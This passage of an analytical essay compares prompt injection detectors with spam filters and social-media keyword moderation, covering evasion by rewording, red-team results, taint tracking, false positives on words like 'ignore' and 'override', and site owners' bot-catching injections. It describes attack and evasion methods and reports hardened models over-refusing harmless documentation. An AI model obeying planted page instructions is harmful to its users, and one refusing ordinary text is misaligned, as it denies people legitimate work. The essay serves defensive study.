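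4. **Test** the new version on attacks and harmless text that were not in its training data.
5. **Deploy** it, and keep the old version available in case false alarms increase.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a process of this kind for Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its human and automated testers, a reward programme for outside researchers, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, and add it to a catalogue. Software then generates variants, which Google divides into training and validation sets. To test an update, Google simulates attacks on its applications with the defence switched on and off.

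If Google puts variants of the same attack in both the training and test sets, the test resembles Fomin's ordinary test and will probably make the detector look too good. Keeping all the variants of an attack in one set would better show how the detector handles new attacks. Gavish doesn't say which method Google uses.

In urgent cases, Google can change a configuration file more quickly than it can retrain a model. Its quick fixes include regular expressions, similar to keyword lists, that block a particular attack. Attackers can easily evade such a rule, but it can stop exact copies of the attack while Google prepares a better fix.

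Noticing new attacks is the hardest step to speed up. Piet and colleagues tried to find new jailbreaks by their effects, regardless of wording. Their software separated a suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, attached it to ten other harmful requests, and tested whether a model answered them. This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful machine-generated attacks, most of which the retrained detector had missed, but it did worse than that detector on familiar jailbreaks. An operator of agents could similarly give suspicious text to an isolated copy of the agent, with imitation tools, and watch what the copy tries to do.

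### How long a new wording stays open

A hypothetical example shows how the speed of the cycle affects exposure. Suppose a new wording that the detector misses appears every T days, and defenders need L days from its first use to deploy a fix. Over a long period of D days, D/T such wordings appear, and each works for L days. The average number that work at any one time is

(D/T × L) / D = L/T

Here L is how long a wording evades the detector, and T is the average time between new wordings. If new wordings appear at regular intervals, the detector is exposed for a share L/T of the time when L is shorter than T, and all of the time otherwise. If they appear at random times, the exposed share is 1 − e^(−L/T), because the periods when wordings work sometimes overlap and sometimes leave long gaps between them.

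| T (days between new wordings) | L (days to fix) | L/T | Time exposed, regular intervals | Time exposed, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0.2 | 20% | 18% |
| 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 100% | 78% |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 100% | Nearly 100% |

If attackers use each working wording u times a day, the detector misses an average of u × L/T attacks a day, so halving the repair time halves the misses. If noticing a new wording takes 9 days of the 15-day repair, testing takes 3, and labelling, retraining and deployment take 1 each, then instant retraining would save only one day, while noticing the wording within two days would save seven.

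Real attackers may not spread their attempts evenly. Someone who expects a fix within two weeks has a reason to send everything on the first day, and then even a five-day fix comes too late. Quick fixes help most against wordings that spread gradually from one attacker to the next.

A detector that generalises well can reduce exposure even if repairs stay slow. If T is now the average time between all new wordings, and the detector already catches a share g of them, the average number that work at any moment is (1 − g) × L/T. Raising g from 50% to 95% cuts exposure tenfold, as much as shortening the repair time from 15 days to a day and a half. For software that writes a new version for every target, T may be minutes, and defenders can't keep up by repairing one wording at a time. They need a detector that recognises the same request in different wordings, or defences that don't depend on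 wording.

The jailbreak data suggest a small L/T for people sharing jailbreaks in 2023. With correct labels and a 0.3% false positive rate, a detector retrained weekly or monthly caught 99.8% of jailbreaks, and one retrained every two months caught 99.6%. A platform's keyword list can have an even shorter repair time, because a moderator who notices a new spelling can add it at once.

### What spam filtering adds to the comparison

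Spam may be a better precedent for prompt injection than keyword moderation. Spammers send text in bulk with software, usually want money, and don't need a community to learn new words. But a person has to read and respond to e-mail spam, which limits how far spammers can distort the text. Search spam is closer to prompt injection because both have to work on software. Search spammers write for the software that ranks web pages, so they can fill a page with text that no human visitor sees. However, ranking software doesn't carry out instructions, whereas an agent may.

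In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied spammers as opponents who react to a filter. They observed that a classifier can degrade rapidly after deployment, and that the only remedy then available was to rebuild it by hand repeatedly. They modelled filtering as a game in which the spammer chooses the best changes to a message given the filter, and the filter's designer chooses the best filter given those changes. In spam experiments, their classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

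That approach requires assumptions about what the spammer knows and how undesirable each change to a message is to the spammer. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected the assumption that an attacker knows the filter perfectly and studied how much an attacker could learn by probing it. They found efficient ways to probe linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. Keeping a filter's weights secret is therefore weak protection if attackers can test messages against it.

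Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail. The arithmetic of a naive Bayes filter, a common type at the time, explains why this can work. The filter scores a message as

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

where the sum covers the words in the message, and it blocks messages that score above 0. Each word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers the total. If a message scores 4 and each added word contributes −0.5, nine such words bring it down to −0.5 and the message passes. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail contributes log 1, which is 0.

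A spammer who adds words to get past a filter needs to know which words help. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports Lowd and Meek's finding that adding random or merely common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter. Feedback from the filter would help a spammer choose better words, as it helps people who write prompt injections.

Injection detectors have a similar weakness even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Protect AI's detector gave mildly worded injected instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside an ordinary document. The scores stayed high in meaningless filler of the same length, so length didn't cause the drop. Indirect injections nearly always arrive inside other text, which puts a detector trained mostly on isolated prompts at a disadvantage.

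If a spam filter retrains on incoming messages, an attacker can poison it by sending messages designed to make it misclassify later mail. Virus Bulletin describes an experiment in which a poisoned filter blocked more legitimate messages. An injection detector that retrains on its own labels would need protection against this, such as a limit on how many examples can come from one source and a fixed test set that attackers can't influence.

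Over time, mail providers came to rely on much more than a message's words. A modern filter can check whether the sending server appears on a list of known spam sources, and whether the owner of the sender's domain authorised the message. It can also consider how much mail the sender usually sends and how many recipients have reported it. The open-source filter SpamAssassin, for example, uses its trained text classifier as one component among several. Building a new reputation takes a spammer time or money, whereas rewording a message takes almost none.

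### Where the text came from and what the agent may do

Sender reputation carries over only partly to agents, because a trusted source often contains text written by strangers. A well-known shop publishes customers' reviews, and a colleague may forward an outsider's email. Reputation would help against a newly registered site that imitates software documentation, but it would do little against an instruction in a review on a site the agent has good reason to visit.

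Agents therefore need to track the origin of each piece of text. In taint tracking, the system marks anything from an untrusted source and passes the mark on to whatever the agent derives from it. Suppose an agent reads a bank account number in an email and prepares a payment to that account. The number keeps its mark, and a rule outside the model can block payments to any account whose number came only from an email. The rule works the same way however the email is worded.

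A language model mixes everything it reads, so a single email marked as untrusted can cause every later output to be marked too, and the agent can soon do very little. A system can limit this by planning the task from the user's request alone and giving untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools and returns only specific values, such as a date or an amount. This works better when the steps are known in advance than when the agent has to decide what to do next from what it reads.

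Permissions limit the damage if an injection succeeds. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. Google Workspace has rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence, and checks links in the agent's output. A rule could, for example, prevent an agent from sending anything to an outside address after it has read an outside document. This protection has a drawback too, because some users will want the agent to read an outside document and then send something to an outside address.

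The system can also ask the user to confirm an action. This works best if ordinary software displays the recipient, the amount and any attached files, since an injection could influence a description written by the model. The user also needs a way to recognise wrong details. For example, someone who sees an unfamiliar account number can't tell whether it belongs to the supplier.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) compares several of these layers in a simulation that uses obedience rates measured on real models. Adding a warning to the model's prompt reduced the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeded from 99.8% to 99.5%. With two designs that monitor the agent's actions from outside, the chance was 30.7% and 7.7%, although the lower figure rose to 23.1% if the attacker completely controlled the model. Those two designs ran only in simulation, never with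 a real model, so their figures show how the designs should work and don't account for mistakes that real software could contain.

Rules about an agent's actions can become outdated when the agent changes, but not when attackers change their wording. Each new tool can give the agent a new way to send data out or spend money, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do with the tool before it goes into use.

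### Training models to resist

Developers can also make the agent's model part of the defence. They can label which text is data, for instance by placing it between special markers, and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This is weaker than the separation that databases enforce, because training only makes the model less likely to obey planted text.

Google says that training on newly discovered attacks has made its Gemini models better at ignoring injected instructions without making them less efficient at ordinary work. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is or how well it holds up against attackers who adapt.

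Jain and colleagues ran outside tests of models from earlier in 2026. In these contests, attackers' success rates stayed below 10% against both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even after 15 rounds. Both models have since had successors, so these rates are only a rough guide to the best models of December 2026.

Results also depend on what the model has to protect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all eventually revealed every secret they held. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. The attacker addressed the models directly and could keep adjusting its approach, which is a harder test than a single planted email.

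An attack success rate below 10% is low for a web page that one agent visits once, but not for a service that processes millions of documents. If an injection has a 1% chance of success and reaches 500 agents whose outcomes are independent, about five will follow it. But copies of the same model reading the same text tend to respond alike, so the actual number could be zero or much higher than five.

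Training a model to resist attacks relies on known attacks, as training a detector does, so its resistance can age in the same way. The model also takes longer to update. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and that its safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks. In the earlier example, a hardened model may have a high g but also a long L. A separate detector or a rule about actions is easier to change in the meantime.

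## False positives and the legitimate users they affect

Updating a filter to catch evasions often makes it block more harmless text. Moderators add the substitutes that evaders invent to keyword lists, and a detector trained to catch a new kind of injection may start to flag ordinary text that resembles it. Users whose harmless text is blocked then have to accept the block or change how they write.

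### Why broader lists catch innocent uses

Moderators usually start a list with words that rarely appear outside abusive posts. Suppose a list contains one such word, which appears in 1,000 posts, and 900 of them break the rules. Evaders then switch to an ordinary word that appears in 10,000 posts, only 200 of which break the rules. Adding it to the list catches those 200, but the list now blocks 9,900 permitted posts instead of 100, and its precision falls from 90% to 10%.

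The substitutes people use to evade keyword moderation are often common words. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) lists "corn" for "porn" and "accountant" for "sex worker". It also points out that many terms about race and queer life can either demean a group or show that the speaker belongs to it. Matching words against a list can't distinguish these two uses.

Several of the 19 TikTok creators whom Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed had lost permitted videos, apparently because of a single word. One made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok took down a video containing the written word "harassment" for harassment or bullying, but left videos up when the creator partly masked the word. Another creator said that a video mentioning "gay" and "trans" reached viewers only on the eleventh attempt, after many substitutions. The interviewees knew what had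 happened to their videos but could only guess why. They complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random, missed real violations and was biased against marginalised groups.

Some creators tried to supply the missing context themselves by adding the caption "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing. The caption told viewers nothing useful, but the creators believed it would stop the software from treating the videos as nudity.

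### Who adopts algospeak, and what follows

Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok creators most often disguised words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sexuality. They describe this as a response to moderation that disproportionately censors posts by and about marginalised people. In an interview with Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun said that people of all backgrounds disguise words, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. She added that no public statistics show whose posts TikTok removes or suppresses most.

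Results were more mixed in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), a survey of 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed something. After adjusting for gender and sexuality, disabled respondents had about 2.3 times the odds of reporting a removal. But Black respondents reported removals about as often as white respondents (11.1% versus 12.3%), though they suspected suppression more often (20% versus 12.5%). Straight men reported more removals than straight women, and half of the men with removed posts said these included content some people may find offensive. The survey relies on what people remember and suspect, and only 45 respondents were Black, so it can't show how biased the moderation is.

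News organisations use algospeak too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team responds by using symbols, numbers and asterisks rather than euphemisms, which can be specific to one language or group.

Hughes and colleagues report that people now disguise words "just in case", even where a filter is unlikely to block them. They also note that people with racist views can use the same emojis and respellings as the people they attack. This makes legitimate and evasive uses hard to separate. Suppose a subject attracts 20 permitted posts for every post that breaks the rules, and a coded term appears in 30% of the rule-breaking posts but only 1% of the permitted ones. A post with the term then has a 60% chance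 of breaking the rules. If worried users raise the term's share of permitted posts to 15%, that chance falls to 9%. Blocking the term would then mostly remove permitted posts, which makes the real evaders harder to stop.

Algospeak also causes problems for readers. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a blog post by a researcher who surveyed people's motives for algospeak, objects to writing "grape" for "rape". Survivors looking for support can't easily find such posts, and people who want to avoid the subject can't easily hide them, because their own keyword filters miss the substitute word just as the platform's filter does.

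### Harmless text with trigger words

Injection detectors, like keyword filters, can flag harmless text because of the words it contains. Words such as "ignore" and "override" are common in injections but also appear in software manuals, recipes and office emails. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set for measuring how often detectors flag such harmless uses.

They ranked words by how often they appeared in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless prompts. If R_m(w) is word w's rank in the injections and R_b(w) its rank in the harmless prompts, with 1 the most frequent, the difference is

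Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

A large difference means the word is much more typical of injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable candidates, which left 113 trigger words. The model then wrote 339 harmless texts: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked them all by hand.

Li and Liu compared several detectors on these texts, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks:

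| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Protect AI, second version | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Every text in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. A score of 50% therefore has no special meaning, though the paper describes Protect AI's result as close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 gets a nearly perfect score, but it also misses most attacks.

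InjecGuard's developers, who later renamed it PIGuard, tried to fix the problem. They trained a first version and tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. False positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. A detector can raise fewer false alarms without missing more attacks if it learns something better than a list of words.

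The gain may be smaller on text people write, because the same model generated both the extra training texts and the test. Shire and Kim found that adding harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts like those examples but barely changed the rate on public prompts. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed.

Newer results show progress for some detectors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, used NotInject's 113 texts with three trigger words, then removed the trigger words and tested again:

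| Detector | False positives with trigger words | False positives without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI, second version | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 is far better than the first version. The trigger words caused more than half of the false alarms from Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector. Lakera Guard and Deepset flagged nearly as many texts without the trigger words, so something else about the texts must have caused most of their false alarms.

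Lakera's result is also hard to reconcile with its earlier one. In 2024 it flagged 42 of the 339 texts (12.4%). Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, its rate on such texts would have been 37%. Lakera may have changed the product between the tests, or the two teams may have used different settings.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested general safety filters, which screen for many kinds of harmful content, on NotInject. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on texts with one trigger word to 10.6% on texts with three. On the texts with three trigger words, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% and a new model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Filters of this type can achieve low rates more easily because a sentence about ignoring a warning contains nothing harmful.

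Training the agent's own model to resist injections can cause the same errors. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models on 61 harmless samples, most of which contained words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". A model trained with StruQ, a method that teaches models to separate instructions from data, refused about 70% of them, including documentation explaining how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. Models trained with SecAlign refused at most 6.7% of samples on general subjects but 45–65% of those about security.

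The position of text in a prompt can also trigger a refusal. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the general-knowledge questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. The model had apparently learned to reject whatever came at the end of a prompt, because attacks in the training data often appear there.

### When attacks are rare

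Attacks usually make up about half of a test set, or at least a large share, but they make up a much smaller share of the web. When Google searched the web for known injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues ran a phrase search of Common Crawl that matched 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 contained real injections. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 714 had only harmless ones.

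A precision of 48% is remarkably good for such a search. Its 10,674 false alarms came from about 1.2 billion pages, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 112,000. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would do much worse. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of texts that contain an injection, then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

In a set of 1.2 billion web addresses with 9,676 injected pages, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 8,700 true alarms and 12 million false ones. Its precision would be about 0.07%, or one real alarm in roughly 1,400.

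The count of 9,676 is a lower bound, because the search could find only pages with a listed phrase. If the true number were ten times as high, precision would still be only 0.7%. An agent under targeted attack faces a very different base rate, and so may an agent that reads job applications or emails from strangers. With the same detector, the results would be:

| Share of texts with an injection | Precision |
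|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (the web scan) | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

The number of false alarms also depends on the kind of harmless text a detector processes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that judge an agent's whole run. One had an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of runs contained an attack, a threshold aimed at 80% recall gave it 12.2 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. In that test, 27% of the harmless runs were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Precision rose to 11.7% without any such runs and fell to 3.9% when all the harmless runs were of this kind. A company whose agents read security reports all day should therefore expect more false alarms than the published average.

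Long documents add to the problem. Many detectors split a text into windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. If each of N windows has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the document's rate is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a false positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows. Bringing the document's rate down to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window. The real rate for the document should be below 98%, because so many windows in a short document must overlap heavily, which makes their errors similar. False positives also accumulate across separate tool outputs. At a rate of 1% per output, a task with 30 outputs has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

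### Why operators raise the threshold

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that false positives interrupt legitimate work, add costs and reduce trust in the safeguard. Operators may tolerate very few of them. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that at one setting, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and blocked 3% of harmless use. According to the paper, probably no model provider would want to deploy it.

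The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, which costs recall. To see how much, suppose that the scores of harmless pages and of injections each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the detector starts with the rates assumed for the web scan:

| False positive rate | Recall | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 12 million | 8,700 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1.2 million | 6,800 | 0.6% |
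| 0.01% | 46% | 120,000 | 4,400 | 3.5% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 12,000 | 2,500 | 17% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the trend is the same for any detector. Higher thresholds also make evasion easier. In the first row, an attacker has to lower an average injection's score by about 1.3 standard deviations to get it through. In the third, an average injection passes without any rewording. Attackers therefore benefit when operators raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, even though the attackers did nothing to cause those alarms.

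Setting the threshold is harder in practice than in a test, because an operator has to choose it before seeing the traffic. Liu chose each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used to evaluate it, and points out that this favours the detectors.

Low precision doesn't always make a detector useless, because a missed attack may cost far more than a false alarm. If the cost of a false alarm is c and a caught attack saves L, an alarm is worth acting on when

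precision × L > (1 − precision) × c

When only one alarm in 1,400 is real, catching an injection would have to prevent about 1,400 times as much harm as a false alarm causes for the detector to be worth using. That could be true for an agent that controls a bank account, but it is unlikely for one that summarises web pages, where most injections are pranks or nuisances and few succeed.

Operators can also make each false alarm less disruptive. If an alarm only stops the agent from sending anything out until the user confirms, a false one causes a short delay instead of a failed task, so the threshold can stay low. Operators can also add a second check, like those Google ran on its phrase matches. In the web example, a second check that kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would raise precision from 0.07% to about 6%. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but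 both may well flag a tutorial that quotes an injection.

### Site owners with a fair claim

Some flagged text really is an injection, but its author has an understandable reason for writing it. Khodayari and colleagues found data-protection injections, about half of which concerned personal information and came from 1,501 hosts. The other half concerned copyright and came from only 357 hosts, which suggests that these were larger publishers. Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away, but AI agents don't consistently obey it.

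Most of the injections meant to identify bots are instructions for any AI reading the page to include a certain word in its reply. They appear in places like sign-up forms, forums and support chats, and some employers use them to spot applications that an agent filled in. Another 598 are honeypots, designed to make the agent reveal itself by, for example, contacting a particular address.

Like legitimate users of algospeak, these authors use the same wording as people with bad intentions. Nearly all the injections from both groups are attempts to replace the model's task, so a detector could not reliably use that feature to tell the groups apart.

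The comparison also fails in other ways. A sex educator whose video TikTok removes has broken no rule, so the removal is a mistake. But a detector is correct to flag a site owner's injection, because the text is an attempt to instruct somebody else's agent. The person using that agent, such as a disabled applicant who relies on it to fill in forms, may have a fair claim of their own. Some owners also do more than refuse access. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to another page, which sent them endless text to waste their resources.

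The effect of blocking on authors also depends on what they wanted. Creators want people to see their videos, so a false positive defeats their purpose. If a detector makes an agent drop a page whose owner wanted to keep AI systems out, the owner gets roughly what they asked for. But a detector that removes a bot check harms the check's owner by letting the agent pass as a person.

Operators can honour a notice on a page without letting the page direct a model. A notice that says not to train on the page doesn't conflict with a user's request to summarise it, so the agent can carry on with the summary. Whoever collects training data can use ordinary software to find the notice and honour it. Operators shouldn't honour an instruction to output random numbers, even if its author meant it as protection.

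### Whether ordinary writers will reword

Injection detectors already over-block harmless text, as keyword lists do. It is less clear whether the people who write that text will respond as TikTok creators did. Studies of detectors count flagged texts but don't follow the writers, so they don't show how the writers respond.

Legitimate authors will probably reword their text less for prompt injection detectors than creators do for platform moderation. Creators can see a removal notice or a fall in views, but the author of a software manual normally never learns that a stranger's agent skipped a page because it contained the word "override". Even an author who knew might not care, as long as human readers could still find the page.

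People who type prompts directly into a chatbot see at once when one is refused and can try other words, so they are the most likely to develop habits like algospeak. Businesses that depend on agents to find their products also have a reason to adapt. If they believed that certain words keep agents away, consultants could sell them lists of words to avoid, whether or not detectors reacted to those words.

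Legitimate users who reword their text to avoid a prompt injection detector would probably do less damage than algospeak does. On a platform, legitimate users and rule-breakers often need a new name for the same subject, so they end up sharing coded terms. Someone who replaces "ignore this warning" with "you can skip this warning" is only choosing another ordinary phrase, which doesn't help attackers hide. The remaining uses of "ignore" would become slightly better evidence of an injection.

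Researchers could use public software documentation to test whether writers avoid words that typically trigger detectors. They would compare how often those words appear before and after a widely used agent adds a detector, using similar words that don't trigger detectors as a control. If only the trigger words became less common, that would suggest writers had begun to avoid them.
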